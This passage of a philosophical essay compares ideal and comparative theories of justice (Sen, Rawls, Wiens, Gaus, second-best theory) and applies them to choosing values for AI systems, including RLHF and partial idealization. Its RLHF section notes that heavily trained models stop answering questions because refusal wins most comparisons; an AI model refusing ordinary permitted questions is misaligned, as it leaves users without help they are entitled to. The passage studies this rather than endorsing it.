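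| How much say people have | A, B, C, D |
| Protection for minorities | B, C, A, D |
| Coverage of situations nobody foresaw | C, A, B, D |

D comes last on every criterion, so the company can reject it without deciding which criterion matters most. It can't reject A, B or C this way, because each of them beats each of the other two on at least one criterion. A beats B on two criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so a majority vote among the criteria produces a cycle of the kind the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Awarding three points for first place, two for second and one for third doesn't help either, because A, B and C tie with six points each.

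In *Reason and Justice*, Sen attaches great practical importance to the difference between an optimal option and a maximal one. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is better. In the example, nothing is optimal, but A, B and C are all maximal. A company that insisted on an optimal proposal would never choose one, and if it was already using D, it would keep using the only proposal it had grounds to reject.

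The circle also illustrates why Sen denies that a series of comparisons must eventually lead to perfect justice. Comparisons are sure to reveal a best option only if there are finitely many options and the comparisons cover every pair without going in a circle.

The rejection of D might not hold if someone proposes a fourth criterion, such as how easily outsiders can check that the AI is doing what it should. A fixed rulebook might well rank first on that criterion. Then no proposal would beat any other on all four criteria, and the company would have no ranking left. The company could not exclude the new criterion just because it has little to do with justice. As *On Sen on comparative justice* points out, if values are as varied as Sen thinks, justice is only one of them. So whoever chooses the criteria has a great deal of control over the result. Sen counts only reasons that survive critical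 scrutiny, but people also disagree about which reasons survive it.

### Whether comparisons need an ideal

A review of Sen's book in La Vie des idées (2010) objects that the mountain example is too easy. Everyone agrees that height makes a mountain tall, but people disagree about whether to measure justice by liberty, collective happiness or something else. This is a fair criticism of the example, but it does not show that anyone needs an ideal. Someone unsure how to measure mountains would need a definition of height, and learning that Everest is the tallest would not supply one.

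Valentini, in *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice?*, agrees that people can see that arbitrary arrests make a society less just without an account of perfect justice, but she points out that they can see this without any theory at all. People want a theory for the cases that divide or confuse them. Is a society that arbitrarily arrests some of its citizens worse than one that leaves some of them destitute? Is a society with the death penalty less just than one that has abolished it but has many more serious crimes?

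Valentini thinks that people need general principles to answer such questions consistently and that Rawls provides some. Rawls gives liberty strict priority, so on his theory a society that violates basic liberties is less just than one that respects them, no matter how unequal incomes are in the second. Torture is clearly worse than a small restriction on movement, but Rawls gives no general method for weighing one liberty against another. Valentini concludes that philosophers should develop Rawls's theory further rather than abandon his approach.

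This reply is mostly about principles, which people can use without describing a society that satisfies them perfectly. Suppose three tax systems would leave the poorest group with incomes of 40, 50 and 55. If everything else is equal, Rawls's principle about the least advantaged favors the third, even if some undiscovered system would give that group 70. As Valentini notes, Sen accepts that this principle can rank imperfect societies. His disagreement with Rawls is therefore smaller than his talk of a new approach suggests.

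Barrett uses this point to object to ideals. If theorists choose an ideal because it best realizes certain values, they can use those values to compare societies directly, and the ideal becomes "a third wheel". An ideal might still help people discover what they value, as when someone imagines a perfect hospital and realizes how much privacy matters. But people can also discover their values by watching a film about a miscarriage of justice or imagining a terrible society.

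Valentini also argues that a description of perfect justice is useful in itself, because justice may have an upper limit. It may always be possible to increase total happiness, but a society that has no slaves cannot reduce slavery any further. If justice has such a limit, people should want to know when they have reached it, so they can stop reforming and protect what they have. This could matter for an AI, which might otherwise go on changing a society that had nothing left to put right. But the criterion for judging a society also specifies any such limit. Anyone who understands what slavery is can recognize a society that has ended it, without knowing what the rest of a perfect society would be like.

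Sen's critics are more convincing when they ask where the criteria come from. He wants public reasoning about justice to include voices from around the world, and Valentini asks what he would do about people who think women are inferior to men. If their view counts like any other, the discussion may settle very little, but if Sen discounts it, he has already assumed that people are moral equals. Dowding, in *What is the Idea of Justice?*, similarly argues that deliberation promotes justice only if it rests on some universal principles of reason. Kulicki (2010), in *Transcendental and Comparative Theories of Justice*, adds that people need to know which actions are permissible as well as which results are better. Public discussion cannot settle which actions are permissible when people dispute the legitimacy of the forum.

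These objections suggest that Sen needs some fixed principles, but not that he needs a picture of a perfect society. In Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), Ingrid Robeyns thinks Sen is wrong to call ideal theory redundant, but that this matters little because the important part of his argument is that theorists should spend more of their time on how to reduce injustice.

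### Training an AI on comparisons

Some AI developers may already have taken that advice without knowing it. Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, argues that the usual way of training language models is nonideal theory in practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), judges, usually people but sometimes another AI, see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Engineers use many of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Many of the prompts come from "red teamers", who try to get the model to help with crimes or produce hate speech.

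Nobody in this process has to describe a perfectly just AI. The judges only compare options, the companies' policies mostly list things the model must not do, and engineers fix faults as they appear. Pattison contrasts this with earlier work on algorithmic fairness that used ideal metrics.

Pattison has two reasons for doubting that the model picks up an ideal from the judges. Models that get too much of this training stop answering questions, which suggests that they have learned to avoid harm rather than to aim at something good. Models also give different moral answers in different languages, which would be surprising if they were applying one consistent ideal. Some companies give their models written principles, but Anthropic, which calls its list a constitution, said it chose the original 16 or so in an ad hoc way for research. Pattison thinks such lists make an ideal less necessary,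 because they name the things that matter without deriving them from an ideal.

In a version of the article published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026, Pattison also concludes that if companies have measurably reduced harm without first describing ideal justice, this is evidence against the claim in political philosophy that the ideal must come first.

RLHF is some evidence that people can rank options without knowing the best one, but mostly in easy cases. Hardly anyone thinks that an AI should help a user burn down a house for the insurance, and Valentini would say that nobody needs a theory to see why. Pattison replies that progress on real systems at least partly answers the charge that nonideal methods suit only easy cases. Models that stopped answering questions suggest otherwise. Not answering is the safest response to almost any question, so it would win nearly every comparison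 if avoiding harm were the only criterion. Companies also want useful answers, so someone has to decide how much risk a useful answer is worth. A judge who chooses between a cautious answer and a helpful one is making that decision, even without a written rule. RLHF therefore shows that developers can make progress without knowing what a perfect model would be like, but it doesn't show that they can do so without criteria.

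### What preferences leave out

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to treating preferences as the foundation of alignment at all. Much of the field assumes that people choose roughly as if they were maximizing a score U. A common version of this assumption makes the probability of a choice c depend on its expected score:

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

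The number β measures how reliably the person picks the higher-scoring option. The choice is random when β is zero, and the person almost always picks the highest-scoring option when β is large.

The earlier example shows what is wrong with a single score. Suppose a third of the judges hold each of the three rankings in the table. They prefer A to B by 2 to 1, and B to C by 2 to 1. Under the formula these odds multiply, so the judges should prefer A to C by 4 to 1. In fact they prefer C to A by 2 to 1. No set of scores fits these choices, and the closest fit gives A, B and C the same score.

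But giving options equal scores is different from leaving them unranked. If A, B and C were exactly equal, a tiny improvement to A would make it the best of the three. If they are unranked because the criteria conflict, a tiny improvement to A doesn't resolve the conflict. The reward model turns a serious disagreement into a tie, which a trivial difference can then break. So although RLHF starts from comparisons, as Sen recommends, it ends with the kind of complete ranking that he thinks people often cannot have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing incomplete preferences with several numbers, or a range, instead of a single score.

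They also argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values, and may have no fixed rate for trading one value against another. A choice between two answers does not show the reasons for it. One judge may reject an answer because it is rude and another because it is false, and the record of their choices will look the same. Combining the choices of many people makes this worse, because it mixes judgments about a particular norm, such as whether an answer is harmful, with overall preferences.

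Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose that each AI system meet standards suited to its role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. Different systems would have different standards, and no single AI would try to satisfy humanity as a whole.

Pattison regards the lack of fixed principles in preference-based training as a strength, because it lets developers keep adjusting when people disagree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have the better argument, because a judge who has to say which answer is better needs to know what the answer is for. The "normative ideal" they set for assistants is an ideal of one job done well, much like the standard for a good referee. People can agree on it without agreeing about what a perfect society would be, so they have a reply if Pattison says that they have brought ideal theory back. Their ideal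 is also compatible with Sen's approach, because he never suggested that people should compare options without giving reasons.

### Choices that nobody can revise

Pattison allows that ideals may still be useful when an AI has to plan over very long periods, when it has to promote something good instead of merely avoiding harm, and when people disagree deeply about values. A permanent choice of what an AI should value would involve all three. It would also remove the chance to compare again later, which the comparative approach normally relies on.

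Pattison's evidence comes from systems that engineers could retrain. If a chatbot turned out to encourage self-harm, its developers could correct it. Nobody could correct an AI whose values were permanent, so the success of RLHF is weak evidence that comparisons would be enough for choosing those values.

People making a permanent choice also need to know more than how their current options compare. A visitor deciding which picture to look at next only has to compare the Picasso with the Dalí. A museum that could buy one picture and never another would also want to know whether something much better might come up for sale next year. It would need some idea of how good the attainable pictures could be, though not what the perfect picture was. Similarly, designers who had to choose permanently among proposals A, B and C would have good reason to ask whether some untried proposal might be better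 on every criterion, which they could not learn by ranking the three.

Later comparisons might not be a fair test either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues emphasize that people's preferences change. Those who grew up with an AI that followed C might come to prefer C, and likewise for B. If so, their later approval would be poor evidence that the designers had chosen well.

Sen's approach can take some account of permanence. Designers could include revisability among their criteria, then compare a permanent version of A with one that people could change. If the two were otherwise equally good, the changeable version would rank higher, and designers could see this without knowing the ideal. The two versions would probably not be otherwise equal, because if the public can change a target, a government or a thief might also change it for the worse. That risk could justify some protection against tampering.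 But designers who cannot rank A, B and C should be especially reluctant to make one of them permanent, because experience with the chosen target might show them that another would have been better.

A series of improvements also may not lead anywhere good. Kamm, in *Sen on Justice and Rights*, observes that Sen does without an ideal both in his theory and as a goal of action. These positions are separate, because someone could agree that people can compare two options without an ideal and still think, as Simmons does, that reformers need a long-term goal.

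## Why coming closer to the ideal can make things worse

Reformers who cannot reach an ideal may think they should get as close to it as possible. *Affirmative Action and the General Theory of the Second Best* (Blog of the APA, 2023) describes this as a habit among philosophers. They imagine a perfectly just society, in which race doesn't affect who gets into a prestigious university, and conclude that actual universities should ignore race in admissions too.

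In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that this kind of reasoning can fail. An ideal economy satisfies several conditions. If an economy cannot satisfy one of them, satisfying the others is generally no longer the best policy, even where it is still possible. Economists call this the theory of the second best. The second best is the best option available when at least one condition of the ideal cannot be met. The political theorist Wiens points out in *Assessing Ideal Theories* (2015) that it need not rank second among all imaginable options and could rank much lower.

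### A monopoly that pollutes

Suppose only one company makes a certain chemical. If it sells Q units, the price is P = 100 − Q dollars. Each unit costs the company $20 to make and causes $40 of pollution damage, which the company does not pay for. The full cost is therefore $60 a unit, and the best output is 40 units, because buyers value every unit after that at less than $60.

The company ignores the pollution, but it also holds back output to keep the price high. Its revenue is (100 − Q)Q, so each extra unit adds about 100 − 2Q. The company stops expanding at 40 units, where this equals its own cost of $20 per unit. This happens to be the best level of output. Buyers value the 40 units at $3,200 and the full cost is $2,400, which leaves a net benefit of $800.

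A perfect market would have no monopoly, and companies would pay for their pollution. Suppose the government cannot charge for the pollution but can break up the monopoly. Competition then pushes the price down to $20 and sales up to 80 units. Buyers value these units at $4,800, which equals their full cost, so the net benefit is zero. Charging for the pollution without breaking up the monopoly also does harm, because the company cuts its sales to 20 units.

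| Policy | Units sold | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no pollution charge | 40 | $800 |
| Competition, no pollution charge | 80 | $0 |
| Monopoly, $40 pollution charge | 20 | $600 |
| Competition, $40 pollution charge | 40 | $800 |

The monopoly leads the firm to produce too little, and not paying for its pollution leads it to produce too much, so the two faults offset each other. Whether removing only one of them is worthwhile depends on their sizes. If the pollution does c dollars of damage per unit, breaking up the monopoly changes the net benefit by 800 − 40c dollars, which is a gain if the damage is below $20 per unit and a loss if it is above. An official who knows only that monopolies are inefficient cannot tell whether breaking this one up would help. Lipsey and Lancaster drew the general lesson that while one condition remains unmet, nobody can know without studying the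 case whether meeting more of the others would be an improvement.

### The optimization behind the theorem

The proof is about more than one good at a time. Take an economy with coconuts (good 1), bananas (good 2) and apples (good 3). Let F be the total value of what people get, and let G describe the limits on what the economy can produce. F₁ is the value of a few more coconuts and G₁ is what they cost to produce, and likewise for the other goods. At the best allocation, two conditions hold:

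F₁/F₃ = G₁/G₃ and F₂/F₃ = G₂/G₃

The left side of each equation is how many apples it would be worth giving up for a little more of the other good. The right side is how many the economy would have to give up to produce it. If the two sides differ, producing more of one good and less of the other can make people better off.

Wiens gives an example in which they differ. A monopoly charges $3 for a coconut that costs $1.50 to produce, while apples sell at their cost of $3 a pound. At these prices people are willing to trade a pound of apples for one coconut, but the economy could produce two coconuts for the cost of that pound. Bananas also sell at cost, so the condition for bananas and apples still holds. It seems sensible to preserve that condition even if nobody can do anything about the monopoly.

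Lipsey and Lancaster tested this by adding the broken condition to the problem as a further constraint:

F₁/F₃ = k(G₁/G₃), where k is not 1

In the coconut example, k is 2. They then solved the problem again. The rule for bananas and apples becomes

F₂/F₃ = (βG₂ + μH₂)/(βG₃ + μH₃)

H₂ and H₃ are the effects that a few more bananas or apples would have on the broken condition, and β and μ are weights that depend on how tightly the two constraints bind. Without the H terms, this would be the old rule, but because of them the planner also has to consider how growing more bananas would affect the shortage of coconuts. If people eat bananas when they cannot afford coconuts, for example, the best quantity of bananas will probably differ from the one the old rule gives.

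The formula also shows when the old rule is safe. Suppose value and cost are both separable, meaning that each is a sum with a separate term for each good. In a larger economy, H is then zero for every good outside the broken condition, and the old rule holds between any two of those goods. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, reports that economists treat separability as a special case. This is reasonable, because people in an actual economy use many products together or in place of one another.

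Wiens adds a qualification that many philosophers have missed. The theorem applies when a constraint forces a wrong balance between two goods, but not when it only limits how much of one good is available. If a drought limits a farmer's water, for example, the farmer should still divide the budget between seed and fertilizer so that the last dollar spent on each adds equally to the harvest, although the right amounts of both may change.

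### From markets to principles of justice

Robert Goodin, one of the philosophers who applied the theorem to politics, compared it to buying a car. A buyer's ideal is a new silver Rolls-Royce, but the dealer has none. The buyer may prefer a year-old black Mercedes, which matches the ideal in no respect, to a new silver Ford, which matches it in two out of three. Goodin thought political ideals could be like this. For example, liberty, equality and fraternity might be achievable together only in severe poverty. A society that also values prosperity should not assume that having the other three is the next best thing to having all four.

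The car example, like Sen's example of mixing red and white wine, is convincing partly because nobody expects resemblance to matter there. A car's color is superficial. Goodin conceded that the problem arises mainly for what he called surface attributes, such as market institutions or open borders, and that the underlying values still hold. The example of the polluting monopoly supports him. Competition made the market look more like the textbook market but moved output away from the level that makes the textbook market desirable. On this view, reformers should hold to their values and be flexible about institutions.

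Wiens argues that this does not go far enough, because principles of justice often specify a balance between values, and the proof applies to any problem of the same mathematical form. If a society cannot achieve the ideal balance between freedom and security, it should not necessarily aim for the ideal balance between freedom and equality. For example, a country that cannot take back excessive powers it has given its police might need more economic equality than would otherwise be ideal, because poor people have the least protection against abuse.

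This is plausible, but it depends on treating justice as a quantity that changes smoothly as a society gains or loses a little of each value. Rawls gives liberty strict priority, so no increase in income can make up for even a small loss of liberty. No smooth function can represent such a ranking, so the proof does not cover Rawls's theory as he stated it. Wiens claims only to have modeled one common way of reasoning about ideals, and the warning against approximation might still be correct.

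Some critics of ideal theory have also misapplied the theorem. They argue that because Rawls assumes people have a sense of justice, and many people lack one, the theorem implies that a society should not necessarily aim to satisfy his principles. Wiens objects that the theorem applies to the results of a calculation, not to its assumptions. In Rawls's case, the results are his principles. If a society fails to secure equal basic liberties, the theorem implies that satisfying the principle about the least advantaged may no longer be best. A false assumption might cause such a failure, but it need not.

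So a critic has to show that at least one principle will remain unsatisfied, which Wiens thinks is very hard to do for ideals in general. The theorem is a much greater problem for people who admit that their ideal is out of reach but still recommend getting as close to it as possible.

### Whether closeness can be a guide

Wiens (2014) argues in *Against Ideal Guidance* that we cannot know whether the best achievable society is the one most like the ideal until we have found that society. Once we have found it, we know what to aim for, and checking whether it resembles the ideal more closely than the alternatives do adds nothing. Similarly, an official who has worked out the net benefit of each policy in the table does not need to know which of them is most like a perfect market.

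Eva Erman and Niklas Möller found several faults in this argument. In *Against Ideal Guidance, Again*, Wiens (2022) accepted that their criticisms were "largely correct" and rebuilt the argument. The new version resembles Barrett's "third wheel" objection, that people can apply the values behind an ideal directly to actual options. Wiens adds that the ideal is a poor substitute for applying them directly, because the right trade-off between those values may depend on the circumstances. For example, it may be right to restrict some freedoms where social inequality is vast, even if this would be wrong among rough equals.

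The argument is strong against anyone who can identify the best achievable society, but probably nobody can, as Wiens suspects. People might then want a rule of thumb, and "get closer to the ideal" could be a good one even if nobody can prove that it leads to the best result. Wiens allows for this. He says his argument concerns which principles a society should actually realize, and that aiming for something else might be the most effective way to realize them. He wants defenders of ideals to compare the likely results of aiming for the ideal with those of aiming for something else.

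Barrett (2022), in *Deviating from the ideal*, also calls the benchmark redundant, although he thinks that earlier criticisms of it fail.

A defender of the benchmark could avoid the second-best problem by defining distance as how much worse a society is than the ideal overall. Coming closer would then be an improvement by definition. But nobody could measure this distance without already knowing how good the society was. If distance instead means the number of ideal features that a society lacks, anyone can measure it, but it may be misleading. *Adversariality and Ideal Argumentation*, which applies the theorem to the virtues of people who argue, likewise maintains that approximating an ideal can be understood in more than one way. Advice to come closer to an ideal is of little use unless it specifies which kind of closeness it means.

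In *The Best and the Rest*, Wiens (2024) argues that models of ideal societies give no reason to prefer one policy or principle to another, but that they help people work out what they mean by words such as "freedom" and "equality". This seems too pessimistic if closeness to the ideal turns out to be a good rule of thumb for choosing policies in some area, but he is right that someone would have to show this.

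### When getting closer is safe

The theorem shows that approximation can fail, not that it usually does. In *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, Hammerton and Patra imagine someone who wants to quit drinking. Experts advise going to Alcoholics Anonymous, staying away from alcoholic friends and getting rid of the whisky. The nearest meeting is too far away, but that isn't a good reason to keep the whisky.

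The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued more generally that when a government can achieve neither the ideal nor the second best, it does best, in a wide range of circumstances, to satisfy the ideal conditions one at a time. This makes some sense if officials don't know in which direction to depart from a rule, since the rule itself is then a reasonable guess. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, objects to Ng's conclusion and stresses that the effect of any one policy change depends on its context.

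The polluting monopoly suggests that Lipsey is right, but also that officials may not need much information. If they break up the monopoly, they can expect to gain $400 if their best estimate of the pollution damage is $10 a unit, and to lose $400 if it is $30. A rough estimate of that damage is more useful here than any general presumption for or against getting closer to the ideal.

Some things are also good whatever happens to the rest. Wiens borrows an example from Estlund in which a doctor prescribes an ounce a day of each of two medicines. They strengthen each other's effects, but the doctor says that, up to an ounce, more of either is always better than less. So a patient who can get only half an ounce of one should still take a full ounce of the other. The medicines interact, so they are not strictly separable, but taking one without the other is safe because neither does harm alone.

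Some political values are probably like this. Ending torture would probably not make any society less just, however badly it treated people in other ways. Freedom of contract is less reliably good, since it may hurt people who have nothing to bargain with. So reformers should ask whether each part of an ideal depends on the others, instead of accepting or rejecting approximation as a whole.

Jubb (2016), in *Norms, Evaluations, and Ideal and Nonideal Theory*, has the more basic objection that many critics misunderstand what ideal theory is for. Jubb thinks that ideal theory in Rawls's sense sets out the rules that people and institutions ought to follow, while these critics assume that a theory of justice should rank states of affairs so that people can bring about better ones. If Jubb is right, falling short of the ideal in one place need not change what people ought to do elsewhere. For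 example, a judge should refuse bribes even if every other judge takes them, and does not have to calculate the effect on the legal system first.

This protects some duties from the second-best problem, but not every decision. A government still has to choose among policies when other people are breaking the rules, and it usually has to consider the results. An AI that followed Arbital's formula would also get little help from Jubb's objection, since it would choose every action by ranking outcomes.

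Berg thinks that reformers who use nonideal theory alone, without an ideal, face this problem too. Someone who removes faults one at a time, as Pattison says AI engineers do, might remove a fault that was offsetting another, just as someone who adds ideal features one at a time might.

### Reflection with only some of the improvements

Estlund uses the second-best problem against the idea that actual debate should resemble ideal debate as closely as possible. One can infer that the problem also matters for computed reflection, because an AI would have to work out what people would think if they were improved in many ways, and it might get only some of the improvements right. Its partly idealized verdict could then be worse than an unimproved one, though designers might assume it would be better.

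Suppose Leila is on a city council that pays for a program to help former prisoners find work. In fact, 60% of participants find steady jobs, but the program's brochure gives the figure as 80%. Leila is prejudiced against former prisoners and subtracts 15 percentage points from any success rate she reads about them. She votes to close a program if she thinks its success rate is below 50%, to expand it if she thinks the rate is above 70%, and otherwise to leave it unchanged. The numbers are invented to make the problem easy to see.

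| Version of Leila | Figure she reads | Her estimate | Error | Her vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 80% | 65% | 5 points | Keep |
| More information | 60% | 45% | 15 points | Close |
| Less bias | 80% | 80% | 20 points | Expand |
| Both | 60% | 60% | None | Keep |

Leila is exactly right with both improvements, but either one alone leaves her further from the truth than when she started and changes her correct vote to an incorrect one. This happens because her prejudice had been offsetting the error she took from the brochure. An AI that gave her the true figures and then acted on her improved judgment would close a program that she would want to keep if she were also free of prejudice.

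This could happen even if the AI made no mistakes. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would remove Leila's prejudice if she regrets it, but if she is content with it, the AI might give her all the facts and leave the prejudice in place. The reflection would then be complete by its own definition but still be the kind of partial improvement that can make things worse.

Some improvements are safer than others. Let b be the error that comes from the brochure and p the error that comes from Leila's prejudice, and suppose that she also makes random slips, which are independent of these and equally likely to raise or lower her estimate. If v is the variance of the slips, her average squared error is

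(b + p)² + v

Reducing v helps whatever the other errors are. In the example, b is 20 and p is −15, so the first term is 25. Correcting the brochure alone raises it to 225, and removing the prejudice alone raises it to 400. If both errors had been in the same direction, correcting either would have helped. This suggests that an AI can safely correct slips caused by tiredness or carelessness, but should be more cautious about removing one systematic error when it does not know the others.

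The example does not show how common such offsetting errors are. Researchers could find out more by randomly dividing people into four groups that receive better information, help in overcoming a known bias, both, or neither. They would ask questions whose answers they could check later, such as how many people in a training program will find work. If q is the average quality of a group's answers, the usual measure of interaction is

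q(both) − q(information) − q(less bias) + q(neither)

If quality is minus the size of the error, the interaction in Leila's case is 0 + 15 + 20 − 5 = 30. But a positive interaction does not by itself show that partial improvement is dangerous. Suppose Estlund's medicines give a benefit of 3 if the patient takes either one alone, 10 with both and 0 with neither. The interaction is 10 − 3 − 3 + 0 = 4, which is also positive, even though each medicine helps on its own. Researchers would also have to check whether people who received only one improvement were worse off than people who received neither.

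Researchers should also vary the amount of each improvement, because someone who reads half of a file might do worse than someone who reads none of it or all of it. Even if each improvement is only present or absent, five of them (full information, unlimited time, no coercion, no self-deception and equal voice) make 32 combinations. An AI could simulate all of them, but the simulations would be good evidence only if the AI had correctly predicted how real people answered in the combinations that researchers could test.

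Moral questions are harder to test because nobody has a list of correct answers. Researchers could treat the judgments of people with both improvements as correct and see whether people with only one moved toward them. This assumes that the two improvements together are enough to make judgments correct, which might be false if another bias remained. Answers to factual questions are better evidence, but people might reason differently about what matters to them.

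In the meantime, an AI could report how its verdict changes as it adds each improvement. If Leila's predicted vote switched from keeping the program to closing it and back again, that would be a reason to look for offsetting errors before acting. A steady verdict would be more reassuring, but only for the improvements the AI had tried.

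## Aiming at a distant ideal

The second-best problem affects reformers who try to make their society resemble an ideal. It matters less for those who want to reach the ideal eventually, because the way there may lead through arrangements that resemble it less. A driver may similarly have to start by driving away from a destination across a lake. Barrett (2020), in *Social Reform in a Complex World*, counts a change as progress toward an ideal if it makes society likely to get there sooner, or more likely to get there at all, whether or not it makes society more like the ideal. Simmons thinks that reformers need an ideal as a target in this sense.

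### Why reformers might need a destination

In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory*, Simmons uses Sen's mountain analogy to argue against him. A climber who wants to reach the top of Everest can't choose between two lower peaks by height alone, because the higher one might be a dead end. Similarly, Simmons argues, a reform that makes things better now may slow or "permanently block" progress toward full justice. He does not think the distant goal always comes first, and he puts moral limits on what reformers may do to reach it.

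Barrett rejects Simmons's conclusion but explains how one reform could make a later one harder to achieve. A reform may create a group with an interest in keeping it. Suppose a country without public health care requires large employers to insure their workers. Many people gain, but insurers and well-insured workers now have something to lose, and they may defeat a later plan to cover everyone. A reform can also provoke a backlash, as the prohibition of alcohol did. The order of reforms can matter too. Barrett mentions some evidence that immigration reduces public support for welfare programs. If it does, a country that wanted both open borders and generous programs might get them only by starting with the programs.

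Simmons seems right that reformers should not choose reforms only by their immediate effects, but this does not show that they need a picture of perfect justice. Someone who does not know what a perfect society would be like can still see that a powerful insurance lobby will be hard to remove.

### Gaus's landscape

The philosopher Gerald Gaus built a model from the mountain comparison in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). Each point in his landscape is a possible set of social arrangements. Similar sets are close together, and a point's height represents how just those arrangements would be.

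In a reply to critics, Gaus (2018) uses an example adapted from the social scientist Scott Page. A society can run each of ten areas of life by a market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible arrangements. Gaus reduces this to four areas (public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs) and 81 arrangements. At present, a bureaucracy provides public goods and the market handles the other three areas. A market socialist's ideal is to keep the market for private goods and run the other three areas by democratic vote. She scores the present at 50 and the ideal at 100.

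One reform is to put public goods to a vote. This brings the society a step closer to her ideal, but the score falls to 40 because the market still sets incomes, so the rich may control the voting. Another is to let a bureaucracy set incomes. This makes incomes fairer and raises the score to 60, but it gives power to officials and leads away from the self-government she wants. She has to choose between the reform that improves things now and the one that leads toward her ideal. Gaus calls this "The Choice". The *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) quotes his description of the immediate improvements as "relatively certain (perhaps large) local improvements in justice".

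How often reformers face The Choice depends on how much institutions affect one another. Gaus borrows a model from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, in which an organism has N genes and each interacts with K others. If K is zero, each gene adds its own amount to the organism's fitness, and improving the genes one at a time leads to the best organism. If K is N − 1, every gene interacts with every other, and an organism's fitness is no guide to that of another that differs by a single gene. Unless K is very low, there are usually many peaks, where any single change lowers fitness although a fitter organism is possible. Gaus thinks institutions are like this. He cites the fieldwork of Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who found that changing one rule can alter the effects of the others.

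His other main claim is that people can reliably judge only arrangements close to their own. Economists who wrongly predict that a higher minimum wage will cause unemployment can correct their model when the figures come in, but there are no figures for an economy that nobody has tried. An error about one institution also leads to errors about every institution that interacts with it. Suppose a forecaster has a 90% chance of being right about each change, provided the earlier forecasts were right. The chance of being right about ten changes together is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Gaus is more pessimistic, because he thinks people mostly have no useful probabilities for more distant arrangements. He also expects them to revise their ideal as they approach it and learn more, so they may find that they have already passed it.

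Reformers can often improve things and approach the ideal at the same time. In those cases they don't need the ideal, because they would choose the same reform without it. Gaus's argument concerns the cases where the ideal would change which reform they choose.

One weakness of the model, which Gaus acknowledges, is that the distances depend on who is judging them. If the market socialist regarded official control of incomes as a step toward democratic control, the reform that scores 60 would also lead toward her ideal, and she would face no conflict. Gaus concludes that people with different views can help one another by noticing routes that others have missed. But the people who see things most differently are also the hardest to understand. An atheist and an evangelical Christian may dismiss each other completely, though Gaus thinks they might still learn from each other through people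 in between who talk to both.

Wiens (2017) warns that people who let a metaphor define a subject can permanently overlook parts of that subject. Gaus replies that his landscape is a formal model and no longer a metaphor. But Barrett points out that the model always counts becoming more similar to a distant arrangement as progress toward it. In politics, a step that increases the similarity can create an interest group or a backlash that prevents the next step. This risk gives reformers even more reason for caution than Gaus's own argument does.

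### When setting out is worthwhile

Suppose seven neighboring arrangements score 4, 6, 5, 3, 2, 7 and 10, and society stands at 6. Both of its neighbors are worse, so a reformer who accepts only immediate improvements will stay there. Someone else proposes setting out for 10. If the attempt succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends at 2, it has a better expected result than staying when

10p + 2(1 − p) > 6

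which means that p must be more than one half. This leaves out the costs of the journey. Suppose each step takes a generation, so that people live through 5, 3, 2 and 7 before anyone reaches 10. If the attempt fails, society stays at 2 from the third generation on. Add up the scores of all the generations, and let T be the number that live after the first four. Setting out is then better only if

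p > (12 + 4T)/(5 + 8T)

| Generations after the first four | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Not worthwhile even if success is certain |
| 2 | 95% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 10 | 61% |
| 100 | 51% |

The attempt looks best to someone who gives the distant future full weight and expects it to be long. Even then, the required chance approaches one half but never falls below it.

The score of 10 is uncertain too. Schmidtz (2016), in *Ideal Theory for a Political World*, distinguishes between learning that a ravine blocks the way to a picnic spot and learning that the spot would be a terrible place to eat. In the example, p accounts only for the first risk, that the way is blocked. If the best estimate of the destination's score is v instead of 10, then p must be more than 4/(v − 2), even ignoring any losses along the way. At v = 8 the required chance is two thirds, and at v = 6 no chance is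 high enough. There is also reason to expect the score to be lower than it looks, because whoever picks the highest of thousands of uncertain estimates will probably pick one that is too high.

Schmidtz therefore treats ideals as untested hypotheses. Rawls wrote that nonideal theory "lacks an objective" until theorists have identified the ideal, at least in outline. Schmidtz thinks it is a mistake to consider the ideal settled before moving on to practice, because practice may show that the supposed ideal was not worth wanting.

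In *Pursuing social progress*, Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens (2026) used computer simulations to estimate how such journeys might go. They generated landscapes with one to 19 peaks on a 33-by-33 grid and placed simulated reformers at random starting points. Problem-solvers moved to the best neighboring square and stopped when no neighbor was better. Ideal-seekers were given the location of the highest peak and, at each step, moved to the best of the three neighboring squares closest to that peak.

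When nothing blocked their path, every ideal-seeker reached the ideal, compared with 35% of the problem-solvers. Even on landscapes with a single peak, only 54% of the problem-solvers reached it, because some got stuck on flat ground. On average, the problem-solvers finished at 73% of the ideal's value. But 17% of the ideal-seekers' steps made things worse, and the average value along the way was nearly the same for both groups.

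Hankins and colleagues then removed between 3% and 39% of the squares, to represent arrangements that cannot exist in practice. This hurt the ideal-seekers much more:

| With obstacles | Ideal-seekers | Problem-solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the ideal | 67% | 31% |
| Average final value, as a share of the ideal | 79% | 70% |
| Average final value of those who failed | 37% | 56% |
| Finished below their starting point | 6% | None |

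Hankins and colleagues estimate that an ideal-seeker has about a 40% chance of reaching the ideal with only occasional losses, a 26% chance of reaching it after long and serious losses, and a one in three chance of never reaching it.

These results favor ideals more than one would expect from Gaus's argument. But the simulated ideal-seekers always know where the ideal is, it never moves, and neighboring squares have similar values. Hankins and colleagues say they made these concessions deliberately, as a baseline for later models. Gaus disputes nearly all of these assumptions. So the simulations are useful evidence that step-by-step reform often gets stuck, but they only weakly support aiming for an ideal whose location people have to guess.

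### What an AI might know that people don't

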